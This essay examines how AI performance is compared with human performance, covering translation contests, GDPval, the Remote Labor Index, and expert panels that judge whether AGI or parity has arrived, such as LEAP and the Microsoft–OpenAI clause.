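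These experiments involved few people and a single language pair. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with WMT's 2020 texts in two language pairs. Professional translators read whole documents and marked every error, up to five per segment (usually a sentence). The penalty was five points for a major error, one for most minor errors and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. The one human translation from Chinese that WMT's crowdworkers had rated came last of nine, but the professionals ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation. This may be partly because crowdworkers like translations that follow the original closely. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) also found that crowdworkers favoured literal machine output and marked down human translations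 that departed from a reference text.

In Freitag's scores for translation from Chinese, the best machine translation did worse than the best human translation mainly on major errors. It lost 4.26 points a segment for these, compared with 2.71 for the human translation. For minor errors it lost 0.79, compared with 0.74. An evaluator who mostly noticed minor errors would have seen almost no difference between the two.

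### Machines ahead of the human translation

Since then the results have shifted back towards machines, and this time better tests don't reverse them. For some language pairs, WMT has professional translators mark the errors in both human and machine translations. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) collected the results in *REBEAL*. A human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. From English to German, where WMT had two human translations, they came sixth and ninth of 19.

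The exception in the earlier years was Chinese to English, the pair for which Microsoft had claimed parity. The human translation came 12th of 16 in 2023. Evaluators found errors in 87% of its segments, compared with 19% to 42% in the 2024 pairs, so it may have lost partly because it was a poor translation. If a forecaster had asked when machines would beat "the human translation" from Chinese at WMT, the answer would have depended on which company the organisers hired to translate.

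The 2025 contest met most of the objections to Microsoft's test. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that every text was originally in the language the systems had to translate from. Evaluators judged segments of about 100 words within longer documents, and could watch the video when the text was a transcript. The organisers also picked unusually difficult news, social media posts and speech. Even so, the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. In the other nine, at least one AI system was significantly better. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest system overall, beat the other AI systems in 14 pairs. Results varied a lot between languages. The human translation into Icelandic scored 20 points higher than the best system's on a 100-point scale, while the one into Serbian was only in the fourth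 group.

The evaluators' expertise may still affect these results. Professional translators or experienced linguists judged six of the 15 pairs, and they placed the human translation in the top group for five. Either a mixture of linguists, researchers and students at Charles University in Prague or high-performing members of a paid online crowd judged the other nine, and they placed it in the top group for one. A split this uneven would arise by chance only about once in 90 times. It could still have another cause, because the pairs also differ in how well AI systems handle the language and in which agency supplied the human translation. Professionals had also put machines first in 2024, so lenient evaluators can't fully explain the machines' high rankings.

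The human level in translation is getting harder to identify. WMT planned to have people compare translations side by side in 2026. But Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) report in *In the Blind* that ten of its language pairs had no human translation of any kind. They built substitutes by choosing among the outputs of seven AI models. Human evaluators placed some of these substitutes level with the strongest systems in the contest and others up to 17 points below. In its task for automatic scoring methods, WMT (2026) warned that any reference translations would be machine output that people had edited or software had selected.

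People who edit machine output may also now produce better translations than those who start from scratch. In Microsoft's 2018 test, the edited translation scored slightly below the one from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports the reverse, by a wide margin. The edited human translations had an average rank of 1.3 among all entries, compared with 13.3 for those from scratch. Scoring software, not human evaluators, produced that ranking, and it may simply reward polish. Still, anyone asking when AI will match "human translators" now has to specify whether those translators may use AI.

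### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses side-by-side judgements to evaluate paid work in 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. A task might be to produce a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of them.

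Other professionals from the same occupation then see the request with two unlabelled pieces of work, one by an expert and one by an AI system. They say which is better or call it a tie. The main measure is

win-or-tie rate = (AI wins + ties) / all comparisons.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the 2025 paper, at 47.6%, and Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models were "approaching industry experts" in quality. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

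A win-or-tie rate of 50% isn't quite parity, because every tie counts in the AI's favour. The professionals who compared Läubli's articles significantly preferred the human versions, yet the machine's win-or-tie rate was 48%, made up of 37% wins and 11% ties. Claude Opus 4.1's rate on GDPval was almost exactly the same. Ties matter much less for the later result of 83.0%. The experts won only 17% of those comparisons, so the AI won more often than it lost unless about two thirds were ties.

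Two professionals who judged the same pair agreed about 71% of the time. Suppose, to keep things simple, that there are no ties, that one piece of work in each pair really is better, and that each professional picks it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71,

which gives q ≈ 0.82. An AI system that was better at every task would then score only 82%, and one that was worse at every task would still score 18%. Disagreement between evaluators thus pulls every score towards 50% and creates a noise ceiling, which GPT-5.4 may already have reached. Professionals presumably agree more when one piece of work is much better, so the true ceiling is probably higher than this.

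GDPval uses experienced professionals as judges, which addresses the main objection to Microsoft's evaluators. It is weaker on context, because each task comes with full instructions and ends when the work is handed in. In translation, evaluators found some errors only when they could compare one sentence with the next. Similarly, a mistake in a spreadsheet might go unnoticed until a colleague uses it to build next quarter's forecast.

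### Preferred half the time

An AI system can win half of its comparisons and still fail badly much more often than a person, even with no ties and perfect evaluators. For example, this can happen when an AI system and an expert each write 100 reports and evaluators always reject a report with a serious error if the other one has none.

| What happens | Reports | AI preferred | Expert preferred |
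|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI makes a serious error | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Only the expert makes a serious error | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither makes a serious error | 86 | 48 | 38 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

An evaluator's preference counts the same whether the reports differ by a clumsy sentence or a wrong diagnosis. The AI system ties with the expert despite making six times as many serious errors, because it is slightly better on most of the other reports, perhaps because its writing is clearer. If a serious error costs the client $10,000 and a slightly better report is worth $100, the AI's ten extra wins among the sound reports are worth $1,000, and its ten extra serious errors cost $100,000.

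Less careful evaluators would make the AI system look even better. If they missed half of the serious errors in both the AI and human reports, and judged the reports with missed errors on style, the AI would win about 53 of the 100 comparisons. Something similar may have happened with Freitag's translations. Crowdworkers preferred the machine translations, which were close to the human ones in minor errors but had many more major errors.

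Asking whether each report is acceptable would distinguish the expert from the AI. If a client accepts any report without a serious error, the expert's acceptance rate is 98% and the AI's is 88%. This measure doesn't count the AI's better style, but it shows the difference that would probably decide which one the client hired.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI systems on freelance projects that professionals had already completed for pay, including animation, architecture, product design and video games. An AI system gets the client's brief and files. Evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

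In October 2025 the best system passed on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21% in the same comparison. Evaluators had little room to disagree about the first results, because two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would still give the same verdict 95% of the time. At a pass rate of 41.3%, agreement by chance falls to about 52%, so the evaluators' skill and standards now matter much more than they did in 2025.

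In the autumn of 2025, the best AI systems matched or beat professionals 47.6% of the time on GDPval and 2.5% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index has the stricter test, since accepting a piece of work requires more than preferring it, but this probably doesn't account for most of the gap. A client can't use an animation that stops halfway or a file that won't open, however good the rest is. But if a professional thinks the AI's work is as good as an expert's, and the expert's work is good enough to pay for, the AI's work will usually be acceptable too.

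The projects themselves probably explain more. GDPval's tasks mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models produce fairly easily. Many Remote Labor Index projects require the system to work with three-dimensional models, sound or moving images, and then check how the result looks or plays. These projects also took professionals 29 hours on average, about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, so there are more chances for something essential to go wrong. The evaluators may differ as well, since GDPval draws them from the occupation in question. Finding out how much each difference matters would require asking the same evaluators both questions about the same work.

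It is also unclear what score on the Remote Labor Index would count as human performance. It would be below 100%, because a second professional who did the same projects would not always do as well as the first. If the two were equally skilled and evaluators never called a tie, the second would be rated "at least as good" half the time. If evaluators mainly asked whether the client could use the work, the second professional might pass nearly every time. A system scoring 41.3% would be close to parity if the human score were 50%, but far from it if the human score were near 100%.

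A professional translator can score low when judged against another professional. Läubli and colleagues had evaluators compare whole articles from the two professional translations from Chinese, and the second translator's version was at least as accurate as the first's in only 36% of comparisons. Microsoft's system, which the evaluators had found significantly less accurate than the first translator, scored 48% against the same translation. The second translator did better than the machine on fluency, scoring 66% to its 51% or so. When evaluators compared the second translator's accuracy with the machine's directly, they favoured the translator, but not significantly. A forecaster who wants to use the Remote Labor Index as a test of parity would likewise need to know the share of projects on which a second freelancer passes.

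## Expert panels that decide whether parity has arrived

Evaluators of freelance work judge one project at a time, but some question writers ask a panel to judge something much broader, such as whether AI has become as good as people at office work in general. The panel members review the available evidence and vote, and the forecast counts as true if enough of them vote yes. Forecasting researchers call this intersubjective resolution, which means scoring a forecast by a panel's later judgement instead of by an observed event.

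### Why ask a panel

The argument for a panel starts from the fact that each test has its own human level. SuperGLUE's comes mostly from committees of five crowdworkers, ForecastBench's from superforecasters in July 2024, and METR's from software professionals who are new to a project. An AI system can pass one of these levels and fall far short of another, so a forecast based on a single test gives a date only for that test. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, the choice of human group alone moved the date by almost five years.

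A forecast about a specific benchmark may also need a panel, because the benchmark can become saturated before the forecast resolves. In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how well AI would do on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the start of 2031. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's report on the survey, names Epoch AI as the source for the answer. If Epoch stops publishing scores because models have passed 90%, the institute would settle the question with advice from at least three outside experts. Epoch declared the harder fourth tier saturated in September 2026, more than four years before the question closes.

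Evaluators can weigh benchmark scores alongside evidence that no single test contains, such as what happens when companies use the systems, how bad the remaining mistakes are, and results from tests that didn't exist when the question opened. If a forecast reaches decades ahead, "most well-informed people agree that AI has matched humans" may be the only target that is still meaningful when the question resolves.

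The argument works only if people's agreement depends on the ability itself. A panel might instead vote yes because its idea of parity has drifted, or because everyone else seems to think parity has arrived. A simpler alternative to a panel comes from Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, which mentions at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" and suggests asking about several of them and combining the answers into an index. No single definition then determines the result, though Sempere admits that forecasters can find a string of near-identical questions dull.

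### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

In 2019 a project called Parallel Forecast set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical knowledge of AI. Any forecasting site could send the council a question that no published result could settle.

The organisers illustrated the need for it with the game Othello. Suppose someone predicts in 2000 that by 2020 a program will play Othello better than any person, having learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess and Go this way by 2020, and the same method would very probably work for Othello. But if nobody has bothered to build the Othello program, the prediction fails even though the forecaster was right about the technology.

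A council can instead judge whether somebody with a given amount of money and computing power could have built the program using the technology of 2020. The answer is yes if the members are more than 95% confident. This removes the trivial pathway, one of the ways that questions fail on the same group's list. A council with this power might have resolved Metaculus' "weakly general AI" question without anyone having to play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

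The group also used the council as a backup for ordinary benchmarks. One of its questions was whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a school mathematics exam by 2021, and there were three ways for it to come true:

- a credible report of 70% on a set of problems that DeepMind had published in 2019;
- a council verdict that a competent laboratory could very probably (95%) build such a model if it tried;
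- a result on another benchmark that the council was 95% confident was equally impressive.

The Metaculus bundles come true only when the last of their tests does. Here the first success is enough, so if T₁, T₂ and T₃ are the dates on which the three conditions are met, the date for the question is

T = min(T₁, T₂, T₃).

A question like this can still resolve if a benchmark is abandoned, but one loose condition can make it resolve too early. The third condition is probably the loosest, since panel members have to decide for themselves what "equally impressive" means. The question's writers also admitted that a model might reach 70% by fitting the benchmark's quirks, and that they had no good way to rule this out.

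The 95% requirement, by contrast, makes a yes verdict less likely, because a strict council rarely declares success wrongly but misses some real successes. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that a competent laboratory could build the model in time, but expects the council to be only 80% sure in a quarter of those cases. Those cases count as "no", so the chance of a yes verdict is 0.7 × 0.75, or about 53%, if mistaken yes verdicts are rare enough to ignore.

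The organisers kept a database of verdicts, but the council doesn't seem to have settled any question that forecasters still discuss. The council began as a trial staffed by volunteers. Sempere notes that forecasting projects tend to die when the person behind them moves on, which is a risk for any panel that has to last until 2040 to give its verdict.

### The 2026 question on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is larger and better funded. Since June 2025 it has regularly surveyed about 340 experts in computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts get $2,000 for a full year. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. To count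 as AGI, a commercially available system must beat a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance of a verdict before 2100. If a verdict does come by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with lower and upper quartiles of 2039 and 2065, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047. An expert who gave exactly the median answers would therefore put the chance of a verdict by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. That chance would reach 50% only in about 2057, on a straight line between the experts' dates of 2050 and 2065. The phrase "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" in the institute's heading is easy to read as an even chance.

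A footnote in the same post uses a different human level, setting the target as the first year in which a commercial system does better than the best people at nearly all non-physical work. In a profession of 100,000 people, about 10,000 are at or above the 90th percentile, and only one is the best. The footnote also leaves out the cost limit, and it uses the date when the system reaches the target instead of the date when the panel agrees that it has. It may just be a loose summary, but anyone who quotes 2050 has to choose between two standards that could be met years apart.

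Panelists would have no direct way to check either standard. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, with at most a few dozen tasks in each, and nobody has compared AI with professionals on most of the tasks in every office job. Panelists would have to rely on partial studies, news and their own experience. Those who argue for a panel recommend this, but it means the panel's judgements could depend heavily on impressions.

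The same survey included a target that is far easier to check. Experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Panelists could see within weeks that they had probably been too cautious, but they may wait decades for similar feedback on their AGI forecasts.

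### The event and the verdict

A forecast of a panel's verdict is not a forecast of the event that the panel is judging. Let E mean that AI reaches parity by some date, and V that a majority of the panel says so. The probability of the verdict is

P(V) = P(V | E) P(E) + P(V | not E) P(not E).

Suppose a forecaster thinks that parity has a 60% chance, that a majority will say yes 90% of the time if it occurs, and that a majority will mistakenly say yes 5% of the time if it doesn't. Then

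P(V) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.56.

The forecaster should answer 56% if asked whether the panel will declare parity and 60% if asked whether AI will reach it. The gap is small because the panel's missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel out. With this panel, they cancel exactly when the chance of parity is one third. Below that, the panel is more likely to declare parity than AI is to reach it.

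That matters most for early dates. If parity by 2030 has a 5% chance, the same panel has about a 9% chance of announcing it, nearly twice the real probability. A yes verdict would also be much less conclusive. It would raise the probability of parity from 5% to only 49%, compared with 96% if the starting probability were 60%. Dramatic milestones need very accurate indicators for the same reason.

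The verdict will also usually come after AGI arrives, because panelists need time to notice what a system can do and to be persuaded by it, though an impressive product launch might produce a verdict too early. A median date of 2050 for the verdict is compatible with an earlier median for AGI itself. The survey doesn't show how much earlier, because that depends on how quickly each expert expects the others to be persuaded.

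### A share is not a probability

A similar question in LEAP's first survey caused more trouble. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. The average expert's answer for that scenario was 23%, and the institute reported this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

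In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the experts had predicted a vote share, not a probability. The probability can't be inferred from the share alone, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, gives the fullest account of the problem and separates three questions that the institute had treated as one. In the example, an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. For the question about shares, the table assumes that these percentages are also the shares of panelists who choose "rapid" in each case.

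| Question | The expert's best answer |
|---|---|
| Will progress be rapid? | 23% |
| Will "rapid" be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid", if squared error decides the score? | 36% |
| The same, if absolute error decides the score? | 20% |

The last two answers differ because the mean minimises the expected squared error and the median minimises the expected absolute error. LEAP used squared error, so giving the mean would produce the best expected score, but few people would work this out in the middle of a survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, and this question took up three and a half pages.

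The same arithmetic can turn a forecast of the panel's vote back into a chance of rapid progress. Suppose an expert forecasts that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and scores well by the institute's rule. If the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if progress is not, the implied chance of rapid progress is (23 − 20) / (90 − 20), or about 4%. If the expert expects the panel to be unanimous and correct, the chance is 23%. If the expert expects 70% to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and nobody to choose it otherwise, the chance is about 33%. The published figure is therefore consistent with very different beliefs about AI.

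The institute accepted the point about wording. By early December 2025 its report said that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario, although a copy posted elsewhere still has the original sentence. The description now matches the question, but some respondents may have thought they were answering a different one. At least one, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted misreading it.

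Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking forecasters how the panel would vote. He argued that a count of votes can be scored, but a plain statement of belief about rapid progress cannot, because people may still disagree in 2030 about what happened. He added that a panel is more reliable than one member, and that even if a stubborn panelist will call progress rapid whatever happens, it is still useful to know what that panelist expects the others to say. titotal replied that a single number cannot separate a forecaster's opinion about progress from their opinion about the panel. A forecaster who says there is a 50% chance of a "rapid" verdict might trust the panel completely, or might think that it votes at random.

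titotal suggested asking for both the probability of the event and a forecast of the verdict. Researchers could then score the second and use the first to learn what experts believe. The 2026 AGI question asks for the probability of a majority, which removes the confusion with vote shares, but it is still a question about the verdict alone. Vote shares are a sensible target when opinion is the thing of interest. LEAP also asks, for example, what share of experts will name unreliability as a barrier to using AI.

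Karger replied that the criticism had no large effect on the report's results, and titotal acknowledged that it concerned only one question of 18. That is fair, but the question was one of the few about AI progress as a whole, and probably the one most readers wanted answered.

### What can go wrong with a panel

A panel's standards can shift over the years. After the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the research and consulting company Forrester declared that the model met the definition of AGI the company had published 13 months earlier. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), Forrester accuses others in the industry of extending the definition whenever systems get close to it. But Forrester's own definition covers only the first of four stages, and a system could meet it long before satisfying LEAP's. Differences in definition may explain most of the gap between "AGI is here"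 and "AGI by 2050".

LEAP's written definition fixes the human level at 2025, which is a good defence against a shifting standard. But a panelist in 2045 would still have to remember how well a strong accountant worked 20 years earlier, with the software of the time. An archive of professional work from 2025 would help, because evaluators could compare it blind with later AI work.

Careful wording also doesn't guarantee agreement, even among people judging at the same time. The slow scenario in LEAP's first survey is several paragraphs long. In it, among other things, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors told Bouchard that some people thought this scenario had already arrived in 2025, but Bouchard put the chance that it would arrive by the end of 2030 at well under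 one in 1,000. A long description gives people more to disagree about, and LEAP's definition of AGI covers every office job.

The choice of members could matter too, although so far it has made little difference within LEAP. The institute compared forecasts between its four groups of experts 408 times and found a significant difference in 32, not much more than chance would produce. Weighting the experts to match the wider profession left the main results unchanged. Selection may matter more when one panel is compared with another. Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, was relatively confident that AI would transform society, while the skilled forecasters the institute picked for an earlier tournament were more doubtful.

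The institute's summary of the AGI question refers only to "LEAP panelists", without specifying whether they include the members of the public, who outnumber the experts by about four to one. In most comparisons the public expects slower progress than the experts do, so including them might change the result of the vote.

Members also leave. The number of completed surveys fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, and then by only 4%. By the eighth round, 264 experts and superforecasters, about two thirds of the original number, had answered both the first survey and the latest one. The institute deals with this by comparing the same people's answers over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that following individuals may help separate real changes of mind from noise. This can't help with a verdict in 2050,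 because the institute planned to run the panel for three years. Somebody would have to keep the panel going or choose a successor, and a forecaster today can't know who would be on it.

Conflicts of interest are a smaller problem for a big panel than for a small one. Twenty of LEAP's experts, or 6%, work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if all 20 voted the same way, they could decide only a close vote, whereas one compromised member of a three-person council holds a third of the votes. LEAP's panelists can also win prizes for accurate forecasts, which gives them a slight reason to vote for whatever they predicted, but one vote among hundreds will rarely change the result. A small council has the advantage that its members can spend days on the evidence.

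A large panel gives less protection against herding, because its members read the same news and follow the same prominent people. If n people make errors of the same size and any two of them have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is about as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. For 339 experts and a made-up but modest correlation of 0.1, that comes to about ten. Adding another thousand experts would hardly change it. Different companies' AI models also make similar forecasting mistakes, so panelists who consult different chatbots may still get the same wrong answer.

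One traditional remedy is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's views and then answer again. Anonymity stops people from deferring to the most famous member, but seeing the summary still moves their answers closer together. Collecting each person's reasons before anyone sees the results would probably do more to keep answers independent. LEAP asks for written reasons with every forecast and received 1.7 million words of them in its first three rounds.

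Rewarding people for predicting a panel's judgement may encourage herding. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgements about questions that may not resolve for decades. This works well if everyone has much the same evidence, because forecasters can then best predict what other careful people will conclude by following that evidence. But someone who knows something the others don't will score better by ignoring it. A later vote on AGI is less exposed to this problem because the evidence should have spread by then, but forecasts made today are still exposed to it.

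### The panel in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

For six months, an expert panel's verdict on whether OpenAI had reached AGI could have decided who received a large amount of money. Microsoft had been OpenAI's main investor since 2019, and the terms of their contract would change once OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the method for deciding this changed. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to apply in a contract. According to a 2024 report in *The Information*, the companies had agreed on a financial test that required OpenAI's systems to be capable of earning its early investors about $100 billion in profit.

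In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft switched to an "independent expert panel", which would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from early verification and Microsoft from a delay, which is a good reason to let outsiders decide. The announcement did not specify the panel's members, its definition of AGI or the majority it needed.

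The panel could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration, so forecasting its verdict would largely have meant forecasting when OpenAI's managers would want to ask for one, however capable the systems were.

In April 2026 the companies changed the agreement again. OpenAI now pays Microsoft its share through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention the panel, and Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. The panel does not appear to have ruled on anything. When OpenAI's president said in September that he believed the company had reached AGI, apparently no contract payment still depended on whether he was right.

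The companies had a great deal at stake, and they tried a definition in words, a profit threshold and an expert verdict before settling on a date. They had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers, so the change doesn't prove that the panel was unworkable.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has used a less formal panel to judge whether a model could replace a junior researcher. In February 2026 it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of the model automating research and development in any field was therefore very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff because models had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work.

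This is the argument for general judgement in practice. The tests no longer distinguished a useful assistant from a replacement, but people who worked with the model every day knew what the job involved and had evidence that no test provided.

METR (2026) nevertheless found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. Even if all 16 people had said that the model could not replace a junior researcher, up to about 17% of similar staff might have disagreed, at the usual 95% confidence level. The shared employer is probably a bigger problem than the sample size. A yes would have undermined Anthropic's case that its new model was low-risk, so its staff had a reason to say no. OpenAI had the opposite incentive under its contract with Microsoft.

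Anthropic's later verdicts have been similar. It judged Mythos 5 to be "well below the capability level of our human engineers" and reports that outside testing by METR was consistent with this. For Mythos 5.1, it compared the model with its "human researchers and engineers". Neither group is the same as entry-level researchers. A model could be well below a company's typical engineer and still be as good as a new recruit, so forecasters can't answer the original question from these verdicts alone.

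### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own judgement, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern is a looser standard than any in LEAP's definition, because interns vary so much and their supervisors choose their tasks.

OpenAI's figures from November help to assess the claim. Without help, its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A supervisor might well prefer the system to a student if the job is mostly watching training runs, but would not if it requires serving code. The percentages have no human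 baseline, so they don't show how often an intern would finish the same tasks unaided.

OpenAI's announcement and Anthropic's verdicts on its own models are compatible, because OpenAI used interns as its human standard and Anthropic used its own researchers and engineers. A forecasting question that relied on OpenAI's announcement would have resolved "yes" in September. A question that required most research supervisors at several laboratories to prefer the system to a human intern could not have resolved "yes" until someone had asked those supervisors.
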